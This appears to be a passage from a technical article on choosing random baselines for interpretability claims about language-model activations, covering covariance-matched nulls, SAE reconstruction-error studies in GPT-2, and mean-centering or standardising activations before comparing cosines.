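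Sets of random words are the natural null for directions that come from single words. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes a word's activation and subtracts the average over 100 baseline words. A matching null would put randomly chosen words through the same prompt and subtract the same average. For a concept defined by a group of words, it would use random groups of the same size. The random words should be about as common as the original words and split into as many tokens, because word frequency and token count can both affect activations. Only the grouping is meaningless in this null, since each random word still has a meaning.

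Well-estimated directions contain little sampling noise, so the relevant comparison is with the directions of other concepts. Directions from arbitrary words allow this comparison, which random draws from N(0, Σ) can't. They reflect the variation between concepts and include the similarity that comes from the shared baseline.

### Which activations should Σ come from?

The covariance matrix Σ should describe the same kind of activation as the direction being tested. Acharya and colleagues compute theirs from the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens. Feucht points out that such a matrix describes the model's weights, whereas other methods use the covariance of activations over many inputs. Random directions drawn using one kind of matrix would be a poor baseline for directions of the kind the other describes.

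The position of the token matters too. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* measured participation ratios on 240 texts per model and recommends estimating Σ from text with the same format and token positions as the experiment:

| Model | Control token before the reply | Last token of the request | Average over the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
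| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 | 97.3 | 26.7 |

For the Llama model, 1/√PR gives a typical chance cosine of 0.31 at the control token and 0.10 at the last token of the request. A cosine of 0.2 could therefore be unremarkable at the control token but two standard deviations from zero at the last token of the request. If a concept direction comes from activations averaged over all the tokens of each text, Σ should come from the same kind of averages.

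The same study leaves out attention sinks, such as the first token. These tokens distort Gaussian draws much more than they distort differences between real activations. Suppose the sample consists of sequences of 128 tokens, like the 16,000 sequences that Daniel used, and that the first token's activation always points the same way and is 30 times as long as the others. The first tokens then account for about 88% of the variance, and their direction dominates most draws from N(0, Σ). But a difference between two real activations is affected only if exactly one of them comes from a first token, because two first tokens nearly cancel. This happens in only 1.6% of random pairs.

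### Sample size and shrinkage

A covariance matrix estimated from n examples has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so every draw based on it lies in a subspace of at most n − 1 dimensions. For draws from N(0, Σ), the finite sample adds about 1/n to the mean squared cosine, which is itself about 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio. With ten times as many independent examples as the participation ratio, the typical chance cosine is therefore only about 5% too high. If the participation ratio is 40, that takes 400 examples, even in 4,096 dimensions.

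The usual bootstrap, which resamples the examples with replacement, doesn't give reliable error bars for the participation ratio. Estimating the ratio from n examples already raises its reciprocal by about 1/n, and *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* notes that the duplicates add roughly another 1/n because they leave fewer distinct examples. With a true ratio of 40 and 240 examples, the estimate is about 34, and the bootstrap values centre on 30. The study draws smaller subsamples instead.

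The null for a discriminant probe needs far more data because it depends on the smallest eigenvalues. When n is less than d, some of the estimated eigenvalues are zero, so the estimate of Σ has no inverse. Even with 8,192 samples of isotropic activations in 4,096 dimensions, where the true eigenvalues are all 1, the estimates range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The estimated inverse then has about 34 times as much variance in some directions as in others.

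Shrinkage reduces this problem by mixing the estimate with an isotropic matrix:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr(Σ)/d) I

where α is between 0 and 1. In N(0, Σ) draws it multiplies the typical cosine by roughly 1 − α, provided the participation ratio is far below d. With α = 0.1 and a ratio of 40, the typical cosine falls from 0.158 to 0.142. The same α can change the null for a probe completely, because it puts a floor under the smallest eigenvalues. The null should therefore use the same shrinkage as the probe.

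Acharya and colleagues add a fixed multiple of the identity matrix, 0.1 in their main comparison. The effect of a fixed constant depends on the scale of the vectors, so it may barely change one model's matrix but flatten the eigenvalue spectrum of another's. Scaling the constant by tr(Σ)/d avoids this.

### Equal lengths or equal effects on the output

Cosines don't depend on length, but the effects of steering do. Most studies give the random vectors the same length as the real one. *SteerCheck* instead matches how much each vector changes the model's predictions on neutral prompts, measured by the KL divergence κ. For a small push of size c along a direction v of length 1,

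κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 16 times as large for the real direction as for a random one. At equal lengths the real vector then disturbs the predictions 16 times as much. A random vector needs four times the length to have the same effect.

If s is the behaviour score and ∇s its gradient, the change in the score at a fixed κ is

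Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Matching κ separates a vector's effect on the target behaviour from how much it disturbs the model in general. *SteerCheck* adjusts c separately for each direction until κ lies between 0.09 and 0.11 over the next 16 tokens. It uses only the neutral prompts, so the behaviour scores can't influence the choice of c.

Matching lengths takes less compute than matching κ, and it's the right choice when the claim concerns a disturbance of a given size, as in the introspection study. Matching κ is fairer when the claim is that a steering vector targets one behaviour, particularly if the baseline is isotropic, because isotropic draws tend to affect the output less than data-matched directions of the same length. But the match holds only for the chosen prompts and number of tokens, and some random directions may need such long vectors that the formulas, which assume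 small changes, no longer apply.

### How many random draws are enough?

With B random draws, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of draws at least as extreme as the real direction) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the real direction as one of the B + 1 candidates, so p is never zero. *Geometric Evolution Maps* uses ten random directions for each combination of concept and model, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. No single combination can reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

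Testing against several nulls requires more draws. *SteerCheck* uses three families and Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three. With 100 draws per family, the corrected p-value can't fall below 3/101, or 0.030, which is above the study's threshold of 0.01. The study therefore uses 320 draws per family in its main test, which lowers the minimum to 0.0093, and 999 in a later one.

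Repeated trials with one direction don't replace additional directions. The introspection study ran 180,000 control trials per model, but these used only 600 random directions. Computing cosines for more directions takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to use fewer than 10,000 directions.

### Surrogate data in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier with recordings from many neurons at once. Elsayed and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the animals prepared and then made reaching movements. They took the ten principal directions of activity during movement and measured how much of the variance in preparatory activity these directions captured. They divided this by the most any ten directions could capture to get an alignment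 index between 0 and 1. This index was close to zero in both monkeys.

A low index would be unsurprising under isotropy, because ten random directions among 127 neurons capture only about 8% of the variance on average. Elsayed and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of all the recorded activity. These overlapped significantly more than the real ones did (p < 0.001). They concluded that the two kinds of activity tend to occupy different dimensions, which a comparison with the isotropic baseline could easily have missed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* applies the same method to human recordings, with 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces.

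Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) extended this approach from random subspaces to whole artificial datasets in *Structure in neural population recordings*. They asked whether patterns in neural activity are just by-products of simpler features. The data form a three-way table of times, neurons and experimental conditions. The method keeps the averages and the covariances across times, across neurons and across conditions, and randomises everything else. It samples from the distribution that matches these features in expectation and has the highest entropy, meaning the least additional structure. If a pattern is as strong in these surrogate datasets as in the recordings, the simple features are enough to explain it. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* uses the method to test whether rotating patterns of activity in people with paralysis are more than a consequence of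 smooth, correlated signals.

N(0, Σ) follows the same principle, because the normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. The three-way version also allows increasingly strict tests. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses one set of surrogates that keeps only the covariance across times, a second that also keeps the covariance across neural dimensions, and a third that keeps the covariance across stimuli as well. If a pattern first appears when the surrogates keep the neural covariance, that covariance accounts for it.

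Activations from a language model also form a three-way table of prompts, token positions and coordinates. Independent draws from N(0, Σ) keep only the covariance across coordinates, which is enough for comparing two directions. For a claim about how activations change from one token to the next, the null should also keep the covariance across positions, since neighbouring tokens may have similar activations for reasons unrelated to the claim.

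## Which published findings changed when the baseline was matched?

The best-documented case comes from three 2024 studies of GPT-2 small, which began with a claim about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope these features correspond to concepts the model uses.

### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

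In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and used the KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions moved. For comparison, Gurnee replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as its reconstruction was, in an isotropic direction. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused a divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random points did. Gurnee concluded that SAE errors are systematic, so shrinking them further might not make the reconstructions more faithful.

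Several checks supported the result. The whole distribution of divergences had shifted, so a few outliers weren't responsible. Replacing a single token's activation still gave a gap of more than twofold, so the gap didn't come only from errors compounding across positions. Gurnee also ruled out the explanation that SAEs tend to produce reconstructions whose norms are too small. But all of these checks still used isotropic noise as the baseline.

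The shape of the noise matters because the divergence caused by a small perturbation v is proportional to vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information. If the noise has an average squared length of 1, the average of vᵀFv is

tr(F) / d for isotropic noise

tr(FΣ) / tr(Σ) for covariance-matched noise

Suppose the variances along four directions are 10, 1, 1 and 1, and the model's sensitivities along them are 4, 1, 1 and 1. The average sensitivity is then 7/4 = 1.75 under isotropic noise and 43/13 = 3.31 under matched noise, which is 1.9 times as much. A model that is more sensitive where its activations vary more could therefore produce such a gap even if nothing is wrong with the SAE.

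Heimersheim (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that this kind of difference is large in GPT-2 small. The study was meant to test theories that networks compute with more features than they have dimensions, for which they would have to suppress small noise. Small perturbations should then have little effect, and this plateau should end sooner for perturbations towards a feature than for those in random directions.

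To test this, Heimersheim perturbed the last token's activation at an early layer in ten-token texts. Perturbing it in isotropic random directions changed the output much less than using directions based on random activations with a realistic mean and covariance, so Heimersheim rejected isotropic directions as a baseline. Perturbing it towards the activation from another text changed the output more than either kind of random direction, as the theory predicted.

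### A flaw in the matched baseline

Heimersheim's directions had the form a − x, so moving along them partly removed x, the activation being tested. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) fixed this by using a₁ − a₂, where neither activation is x, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, the paper version of Daniel's forum post. They built one set of directions from real activations and another from Gaussian draws with matched covariance.

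They tested these directions on about 2 million tokens, perturbing every position at the input to layer 6. The perturbations ranged in length from 0 to 101. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at this layer is about 82.

The repaired directions still changed the output more than isotropic ones did. The difference between real activations and Gaussian draws, which had been the evidence for special feature directions, almost disappeared.

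Both of Heimersheim's original sets of directions contained −x, so −x alone can't explain why one set had a larger effect. One possible reason is that moving from x by a − x arrives at a, which is a normal activation for another text if a is real but an artificial point if a is a Gaussian draw. Moving by a₁ − a₂ generally doesn't arrive at a real activation in either case. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the result, because these baseline effects might largely explain it.

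Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment. They reproduced the large gap between SAE reconstructions and isotropic noise, but covariance-matched noise generally had an effect close to that of the reconstructions. In layer 6 the two effects were nearly equal, even for SAEs with different numbers of active features. In other layers the reconstructions sometimes had a larger effect than the matched noise and sometimes a smaller one. Lee and Heimersheim don't know whether this variation comes from the baseline, the SAEs or the layers. Overall, the reconstruction errors therefore no longer look pathological, but this hasn't been established for each layer.

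An SAE error, SAE(x) − x, also has a component along −x. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, as in a least-squares fit, its cosine with −x equals its length divided by the length of x. For an error a third as long as x, 11% of its squared length lies along −x, compared with about half for Heimersheim's directions. The repaired baseline is therefore much closer to an SAE error, though not a perfect match.

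### What remains of the original claim

SAE errors can do about as much damage on average as random perturbations without being random themselves. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length, which supports Gurnee's conclusion that the errors are systematic. The matched baseline undermines the separate claim that they are unusually harmful for their size.

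The averages may also hide differences between tokens. Gurnee drew 500 random vectors for each of several tokens and found that many reconstructions did about as much damage as isotropic noise, while many others did far more. Lee and Heimersheim mainly compare averages and note that the pattern was less clear in individual cases. Repeating the 500-vector test with matched noise would show whether some reconstructions still do far more damage than the noise.

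The matched baseline also affects claims about SAE features. All the features that Lee and Heimersheim tested changed the output more than isotropic directions did, in line with earlier work by Lindsey at Anthropic. Compared with matched directions, some had larger effects and others smaller ones. Features from SAEs that use fewer features at once had larger effects. This might mean that they are more important to the model or, as Daniel points out, only that they lie closer to the top principal directions.

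Comparing SAE errors with the matched baseline can still reveal differences between SAEs. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions, not just reconstruct its activations. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors of these SAEs, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply, unlike the curve for matched noise. The errors of ordinary SAEs followed the matched curve closely.

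Nobody appears to have repeated the SAE-error comparison on a larger model. In Llama and Qwen models, such a test would have to deal with massive activations, because *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* finds that covariance-matched directions there nearly all align with a few coordinates. Plateaus, however, have been studied in larger models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) finds regions in which small changes to an activation hardly affect the output, and these regions become more distinct in larger models. This doesn't show that feature directions are special, since a plateau could be equally wide in every direction.

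### Concept directions that differ from matched controls

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, revisited whether feature directions are special, using a test that adjusts for how sensitive the model is to each direction. They rotate an activation towards a direction without changing its length, and record the angle at which the resulting change near the end of the network crosses a threshold. They repeat this for a second direction and for mixtures of the two.

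Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the threshold angles for the two directions, and s the sine for a mixture with mixing angle φ. The study fits an exponent p in

(s cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1

If p is 2, mixtures are as effective as the original directions after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. If p is higher, mixtures need a larger sine to have the same effect. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a sine 6% larger than either direction alone. A direction can't raise p just by being sensitive, because the formula divides by that direction's threshold.

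| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concept differences | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Frequently active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions optimised to change later activations | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Top principal directions | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Isotropic directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

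The strictest control here uses differences between random texts. Each is the average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations, so it involves the same subtraction and averaging as a concept direction. The exponent intervals for these random differences and the concept directions don't overlap. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The concept directions also have exponents above 2 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, although the study reports the random-text control only for Gemma-2-9B.

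This is good evidence that the model treats concept directions differently from typical activation differences, but the match isn't exact. The concept directions come from paired prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", whereas the random texts in a pair have nothing in common, so their differences can have a different covariance. Randomly flipping the original concept pairs, as in one of the three nulls in *SteerCheck*, would give a closer control.

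An exponent above 2 could also arise if the response is quadratic but the effects of the two directions partly cancel. The curve is then a tilted ellipse, and mixtures again have to go further. In units where −1 means complete cancellation, an interaction of −0.11 is enough to produce the same 6% difference. Elsewhere the tilted ellipse differs from the fitted curve by only about 1%, which is hard to detect when the typical fitting error is up to 2%. Random directions are as likely to reinforce each other as to cancel, so their exponents would still average about 2. Repeating the fits with one direction in each pair reversed would test this explanation, because the reversal would turn cancellation into reinforcement.

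Even a reliable exponent above 2 wouldn't be enough to show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, report another difference that remains after matching. They measured how fast GPT-2's prediction loss changes for a very small perturbation along various directions, which is the loss gradient along each direction. From layer 3 onwards, the gradients were larger along differences between real activations than along isotropic or covariance-matched directions.

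This is difficult to reconcile with the nearly equal effects that Lee and Heimersheim found for real and Gaussian differences. If a random direction v has zero mean and is independent of the gradient g, then

average of (v · g)² = gᵀ Cov(v) g

Two sets of directions with the same covariance should therefore have the same mean-square gradient, even if one has clusters and heavy tails. The gap that Olmo and colleagues found must come from something else, such as scaling all directions to the same length or drawing the differences from the same text as the perturbed activation. The gap is weaker evidence for special feature directions than the exponents are.

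### Whitened alignment between languages

Acharya and colleagues used a matched baseline to test a method for transferring concept directions between languages. A common approach finds the rotation that best aligns vectors from one language with those from another. Whitened Causal Alignment adds a step based on a theory that the covariance of the output embeddings defines the right geometry for concepts. It rescales the source vectors so that their variance is equal in all directions, rotates them, and then applies the target language's covariance:

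v_transferred = Σ_target^½ Qᵀ Σ_source^−½ v_source

where Q describes the rotation. The score is the cosine between the transferred direction and the direction for the same concept in the target language.

If the theory is right, the method should do worse when random eigenvectors replace the real ones and the eigenvalues stay the same. Acharya and colleagues compared the two versions across 68 combinations of 17 models and four language pairs. The method beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time with the real eigenvectors and 51.0% of the time with random ones, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.95).

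The method barely improved on the plain rotation. The average gain in cosine was 0.0009 with real eigenvectors and 0.0010 with random ones. Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit to the eigenvalues alone, but a comparison with the plain rotation would have been enough to show that the method didn't help.

The constant of 0.1 that Acharya and colleagues add to every eigenvalue may also have limited what the test could detect. If two directions have eigenvalues of 0.01 and 0.001, whitening would normally rescale the second 3.2 times as much as the first. With the constant added, it rescales the second only 4% more. The result is evidence against the method with this setting, but only weak evidence against the underlying theory.

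### Do concept directions avoid high variance?

The same study reports that concept directions systematically avoid the high-variance directions of the output embeddings. To measure this, Acharya and colleagues add up a concept direction's squared length along the principal directions, from highest to lowest variance, until they reach half of it. The spectral centre of mass is the share of the total variance that those principal directions account for. A value near 1 means that the concept lies mostly along low-variance directions.

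| Model | Concept directions | Random directions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.997 | 0.711 | +0.286 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.792 | +0.116 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.927 | 0.849 | +0.078 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.738 | 0.748 | −0.010 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 | −0.116 |
| Average of 17 models | 0.926 | 0.758 | +0.169 |

Judging by their values, the random directions are isotropic. An isotropic direction has half of its squared length in the first half of the principal directions, which cover well over half of the variance, so its value is well above 0.5. A draw from N(0, Σ) would have a value near 0.5, because it would reach half of its squared length when about half of the variance was covered.

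A covariance-matched null would therefore make the finding look stronger, with an average gap of about 0.43 instead of 0.17. The isotropic baseline is stricter here, and it also suits the claim better. Isotropic directions are sampled without favoring high or low variance, so a concept direction has to exceed the isotropic value before we can say it tends away from high-variance directions.

By this standard, 14 of the 17 models support the finding. The concept directions in Llama-3.2-3B are no further from the high-variance directions than isotropic ones, and those in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMoE are closer. Acharya and colleagues still count all three models as avoiding high variance because of a second measure, the Gini deviation. It compares how fast a direction's squared length and the total variance accumulate, and is zero when the rates are equal. But isotropic directions also have a negative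 Gini deviation, between −0.161 and −0.207 in the Qwen models, so a value of −0.159 in Llama-3.2-3B is not evidence that its concept directions avoid high variance.

Neither baseline shows whether the gap is specific to concepts. The concept directions come from final-layer activations, while Σ comes from the output embeddings, so differences between the activations of arbitrary word pairs might also lie mostly along low-variance directions of Σ. Running random word pairs through the same procedure would test this.

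### Does subtraction explain the result?

Another possible explanation is the subtraction used to compute a difference of means. If two related words both have large components along the high-variance directions, subtraction cancels these components and leaves a difference in the low-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues address this with SAE features and probes, which don't require subtracting activations. The SAE features and probes both have negative Gini deviations, with p-values as low as 10⁻²⁷.

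These p-values appear to come from tests against zero, which isotropic directions would also pass. In Qwen2.5-3B, the Gini deviation is −0.272 for differences of means, −0.185 for probes and −0.175 for random directions. Switching from differences of means to probes reduces the excess over the random value from 0.097 to 0.010. Subtraction could account for most of the effect in this model, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

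The SAE results are somewhat stronger. The Gini deviation, averaged over the five most relevant features per concept, is −0.240 for Gemma-2-2B and −0.276 for Gemma-2-9B. Extrapolating from the Qwen models suggests that isotropic directions would have deviations of roughly −0.21 and −0.24. The SAE features are therefore probably a little less aligned with high-variance directions than isotropic directions would be, but the differences of means are much less aligned, with deviations of −0.389 and −0.364.

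The most convincing comparison uses the output embeddings. Acharya and colleagues subtracted the embeddings of related words and compared the results with 1,000 differences between random tokens. In all four models tested, the related-word differences lay more along high-variance directions, with Gini deviations of 0.046 to 0.103, against −0.071 to −0.124 for the random pairs (p < 10⁻⁴). Subtraction can't explain the gap, since both sets involve it, but word frequency might, because many random tokens are rarer than the words in the related pairs.

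Acharya and colleagues propose that concepts avoid high-variance directions because changes there disrupt grammar. They split each concept direction into its components along the top and bottom 10% of principal directions, and steered models with each component separately. The high-variance component raised perplexity more than the low-variance one in three of five models. In one of the three, Llama-3.2-3B, the high-variance component raised perplexity by 4.6% at the weakest steering strength, and the low-variance one raised it by 2.9%. But the concept directions in this model don't avoid high variance more than isotropic ones do. Greater disruption along high-variance directions is therefore not enough to make concepts avoid them.

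## What do subtracting the mean and rescaling dimensions correct?

Besides matching the random baseline to the activations, researchers can transform the activations themselves so that unrelated ones have cosines closer to zero. The simplest ways are to subtract the mean, to subtract the mean and remove a few high-variance directions, or to put every coordinate on the same scale. These transformations don't generally make activations isotropic, so researchers still need to compare the corrected cosines with a null distribution.

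### The corrections applied to four activations

Mean-centering subtracts the average activation μ:

x′ = x − μ

All-but-the-top, which Mu and Viswanath (2017) proposed for word vectors in *All-but-the-Top*, also removes the projections onto the top k principal directions, u₁ to u_k:

x′ = (x − μ) − ((x − μ) · u₁)u₁ − … − ((x − μ) · u_k)u_k

They suggest a k of about d/100, which is 7 or 8 for 768 coordinates and 41 for 4,096. Standardising instead divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation σⱼ:

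x′ⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Suppose the activations are P = (14, 1, 1), Q = (14, −1, −1), R = (6, 1, 0) and S = (6, −1, 0). Their mean is (10, 0, 0), so centering gives (4, 1, 1), (4, −1, −1), (−4, 1, 0) and (−4, −1, 0). The coordinates have variances of 16, 1 and 0.5. The second and third have a correlation of 0.71, and neither correlates with the first. The first coordinate is therefore the top principal direction, and all-but-the-top with k = 1 sets it to zero. Standardising instead divides the coordinates by their standard deviations, which are 4, 1 and 0.71.

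| | Raw | Centred | All-but-the-top | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of P and Q | 0.98 | 0.78 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Cosine of P and R | 0.99 | −0.86 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Cosine of P and S | 0.97 | −0.97 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Cosine of R and S | 0.95 | 0.88 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Participation ratio | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.29 | 2.25 |

The raw cosines are all close to 1 because of the shared mean. Centering removes the mean but leaves the variances unequal, so the first coordinate still determines the sign of every cosine. For example, P and Q have a cosine of 0.78 even though they have opposite signs in the other two coordinates. All-but-the-top discards the first coordinate, while standardising keeps it but gives it no more weight than the others.

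Standardising doesn't remove correlations, which is why the participation ratio (PR) is 2.25 instead of 3. After standardising, the covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal and correlations everywhere else. If r² is the average squared correlation between different coordinates, then

1/PR = 1/d + (1 − 1/d) r²

and the typical chance cosine is about √(1/d + r²). In 4,096 dimensions, correlations with a typical size of only 0.1 give a chance cosine of 0.101, more than six times the isotropic value. Two standardised concept directions with a cosine of 0.2 would then be two standard deviations from zero.

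### Do corrected cosines match human judgments better?

Mu and Viswanath tested their method by checking how well cosines between word vectors agreed with people's ratings of word similarity. The agreement improved in 13 of 14 combinations of word vectors and dataset. The exception was GloVe on RG65, a set of 65 word pairs. They also found that the top directions encode word frequency, which explains why removing them can make similarity in meaning easier to see.

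Timkey and van Schijndel ran this kind of test on every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They used 4,577 word pairs from four datasets of human ratings, and represented each word by its average activation over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. Standardising worked best, and improved agreement with the human ratings in all layers except the early ones of BERT. After this correction, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers or better. So the apparent loss of word meaning that earlier studies had reported in late layers was mostly due to the effect of a few coordinates on the cosine.

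Centering alone also helped in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. In those layers, one to three coordinates have such large variances that they still determine the cosines after centering, as the first coordinate does in the example. Removing seven directions with all-but-the-top failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removing one direction worked better in RoBERTa, but no number of directions made a significant difference in GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel also tried replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector. This improved agreement in every layer of every model and doesn't require a sample of other activations, but the gains were often smaller than with standardising.

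More recent work finds smaller gains in models trained specifically to compare texts. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) studied 38 models that turn a text into a single vector. Nearly all scale their vectors to length 1, so the squared length of the mean vector equals the average cosine between unrelated texts. Instead of subtracting the mean, Ren and colleagues prefer to remove each vector's projection onto the mean direction, because the result depends less on errors in the estimated length of the mean. Removing the projection clearly improved classification in 29 models and clearly harmed it in none. For retrieval (finding relevant texts), 22 models improved and four got worse. These counts are probably too favourable for embedding models in general, because the researchers added models with long mean vectors after noticing that these benefited more.

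They compared several corrections on five of the models. The table shows the change in the average score, in percentage points:

| Model | Length of mean | Mean subtracted | Mean direction removed | All-but-the-top, k = 1 | All-but-the-top, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | +0.58 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | +0.78 |
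| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.14 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

In the first of these models, unrelated texts have an average cosine of about 0.72, but correcting for this raises the score by only about 0.6 points. A constant shift can make cosines very high without changing which texts are most similar. The top principal direction after centering differs from the mean direction, and the cosine between them ranges from 0.03 to 0.51. All-but-the-top with k = 1 removes both directions but does about as well as removing the mean direction alone, so most of the benefit probably comes from removing the mean.

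Ordinary language models benefit more from removing high-variance directions. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on seven datasets of sentence pairs. In nine of the models, a single coordinate holds more than 1% of the variance. Removing one principal direction from these models raised the average rank correlation between cosines and human labels from 0.324 to 0.364, and removing ten raised it to 0.417. In the other ten models, removing ten directions lowered the correlation by 0.014. Parupudi concludes that the top directions carry useful information in those models.

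Both studies also removed random directions, which had little effect. This shows that losing a few dimensions does little harm, but an isotropic random direction contains only about 1/d of the variance on average. A stricter control for Parupudi's result would remove the principal directions ranked 11th to 20th. This would test whether the effect is specific to the top ten or occurs when any directions with substantial variance are removed.

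### Which mean should one subtract?

The mean can depend heavily on the text used to estimate it. Ren and colleagues describe the mean of multilingual-e5-large-instruct as nearly unchanged across languages and prompts, and the mean over English sentences does have a cosine of 0.973 with the mean over sentences in ten languages. But when they put a classification instruction before each English sentence, the new mean's cosine with the original was only 0.868, and its length rose from 0.849 to 0.926.

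Even these differences leave a lot of shared similarity behind. Let m be the correct mean for the texts in question and n the mean that a researcher subtracts. Every vector then keeps the same remainder, m − n, and for vectors that start at length 1 the average cosine is approximately

‖m − n‖² / (‖m − n‖² + 1 − ‖m‖²)

This comes to 0.12 for English sentences when the mean is from ten languages, and 0.60 for sentences with the classification instruction when the mean is from plain sentences. The instruction changes the mean only moderately, but the vectors vary so little around their mean that the part left after subtraction dominates. For the same reason, a mean from Wikipedia may be a poor choice for chat transcripts or code. Tuomi found that prose and code have different mean directions in Phi-2, which suggests that this problem also affects activations inside language models.

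First tokens can distort the mean too. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel found that the activations of any two first tokens have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 and 0.564 for tokens in other positions. Suppose that each text has 128 tokens, that the first token always has the same activation, and that this activation is 100 times as long as the others. If the other activations average zero, the overall mean is 100/128, or 0.78, of an ordinary activation's length. Subtracting it gives unrelated ordinary tokens an average cosine of

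0.78² / (1 + 0.78²) ≈ 0.38

although their average cosine was zero before. Centering has created the similarity that it should remove.

These tokens can also distort standardising, by inflating a coordinate's standard deviation. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and varies by about 1 elsewhere, its standard deviation over the whole sample is 88. Dividing by 88 shrinks the ordinary variation to about 0.01, so the coordinate hardly affects comparisons between ordinary tokens. Estimating both the mean and the standard deviations without first tokens is safer, unless the researcher wants to compare first tokens.

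Scaling activations to length 1 before averaging also keeps an unusually long activation from influencing the mean more than the others do. In the example with 128 tokens, the first token would shift the mean by less than 1% of an ordinary activation's length.

Scaling after centering doesn't change cosines, which ignore length, but it does affect methods that use distances. Centering alone leaves the distance between two points unchanged because it subtracts the same vector from both, and a linear classifier can absorb the shift in its constant term. Probably largely for this reason, Ren and colleagues found that centering without rescaling changed average scores by at most 0.14 points. Centering and then rescaling improved them by up to 0.59 points.

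### Why centering doesn't change a difference of means

Centering doesn't change a difference-of-means direction, because the subtracted mean cancels out. This is why Mu and Viswanath found only small gains on word analogies. An analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" compares differences between word vectors, which already cancel the common mean. The mean no longer cancels if one rescales each centered activation to length 1 before averaging, because the rescaling factors depend on the mean.

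Unlike centering, standardising and all-but-the-top change the differences between activations. In the earlier example, P − R is (8, 0, 1) and Q − S is (8, 0, −1). The cosine between these differences is 0.97 both before and after centering. Standardising lowers it to 0.33, and all-but-the-top lowers it to −1. Centering the activations therefore can't address a concern about anisotropy when the reported result is a high cosine between two difference-of-means directions.

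Subtracting the mean matters when one of the vectors being compared is a raw activation. If the mean makes up 90% of an activation's length and has a cosine of 0.3 with a feature direction, a typical activation will have a cosine of about 0.27 with that direction even when the feature is absent. Subtracting the mean from the activation removes this overlap. The mean shouldn't also be subtracted from an SAE's feature directions. An SAE typically adds a constant vector to its weighted sum of feature directions, and this constant can absorb most of the mean, so the directions already describe departures from it. To check whether two feature directions are unusually similar, one can compare their cosine with those of other pairs from the same SAE.

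### Can the top directions carry meaning?

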